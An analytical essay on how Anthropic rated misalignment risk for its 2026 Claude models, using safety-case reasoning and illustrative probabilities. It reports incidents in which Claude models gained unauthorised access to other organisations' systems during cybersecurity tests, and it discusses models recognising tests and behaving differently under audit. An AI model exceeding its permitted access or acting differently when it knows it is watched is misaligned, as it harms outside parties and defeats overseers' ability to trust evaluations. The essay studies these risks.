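Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Claude Mythos 5.2 as low when it released the model in November 2026. It had earlier rated the risk for Claude Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible". In June 2026, it corrected a summary for Claude Mythos 5 that listed the risk as "low" instead of "very low", the rating in the detailed assessment. Two months later, it raised the rating itself to "low", citing "increased uncertainty" after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

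Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error gave them real access. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents and missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe. In safety-case terms, the incidents confirmed a defeater against the premise that the test environments were isolated, and the missed transcripts confirmed one against the premise that the first scan was complete.

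Anthropic was right to lower its confidence in response to such evidence, but it still released further models. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company did not plan to release its most powerful internal model but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic kept the rating of "low" in its September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, treats the November assessment as a "delta", a change relative to an earlier assessment, so it rests largely on the earlier work.

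Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*, which covers Mythos 5 and the unreleased model, contains the fullest version of the argument. It makes eight main claims and is much more like a safety case than a list of test results. One claim is that severe, unnoticed misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training processes, how it trained these models, and its tests of them. Each on its own makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". If the misalignment were present anyway, safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

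The four grounds justify more confidence if they are independent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that experience with earlier models leaves a 20 percent chance of hidden misalignment, and that each of the other three grounds is three times as likely to look reassuring if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned. If those three are independent, the chance falls to about 0.9 percent. If they share a weakness and together provide no more evidence than one of them would alone, it falls only to about 7.7 percent. With safeguards that would prevent 60 percent of catastrophes, the remaining risk is at most about 0.4 percent in the first case and 3 percent in the second. Many people would call either figure low, but both are above Greenblatt's 0.25 percent.

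One possible shared weakness is that models recognise tests. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its August argument. For Mythos 5.2, a judge model found that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of the transcripts from automated audits, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much better or worse this made the model's behaviour look. The doubt is whether good behaviour in audits predicts good behaviour elsewhere, so more audits of the same kind would not settle it. Anthropic could reduce the doubt by repeating the audits with the model's awareness of being tested suppressed and publishing how much the results change.
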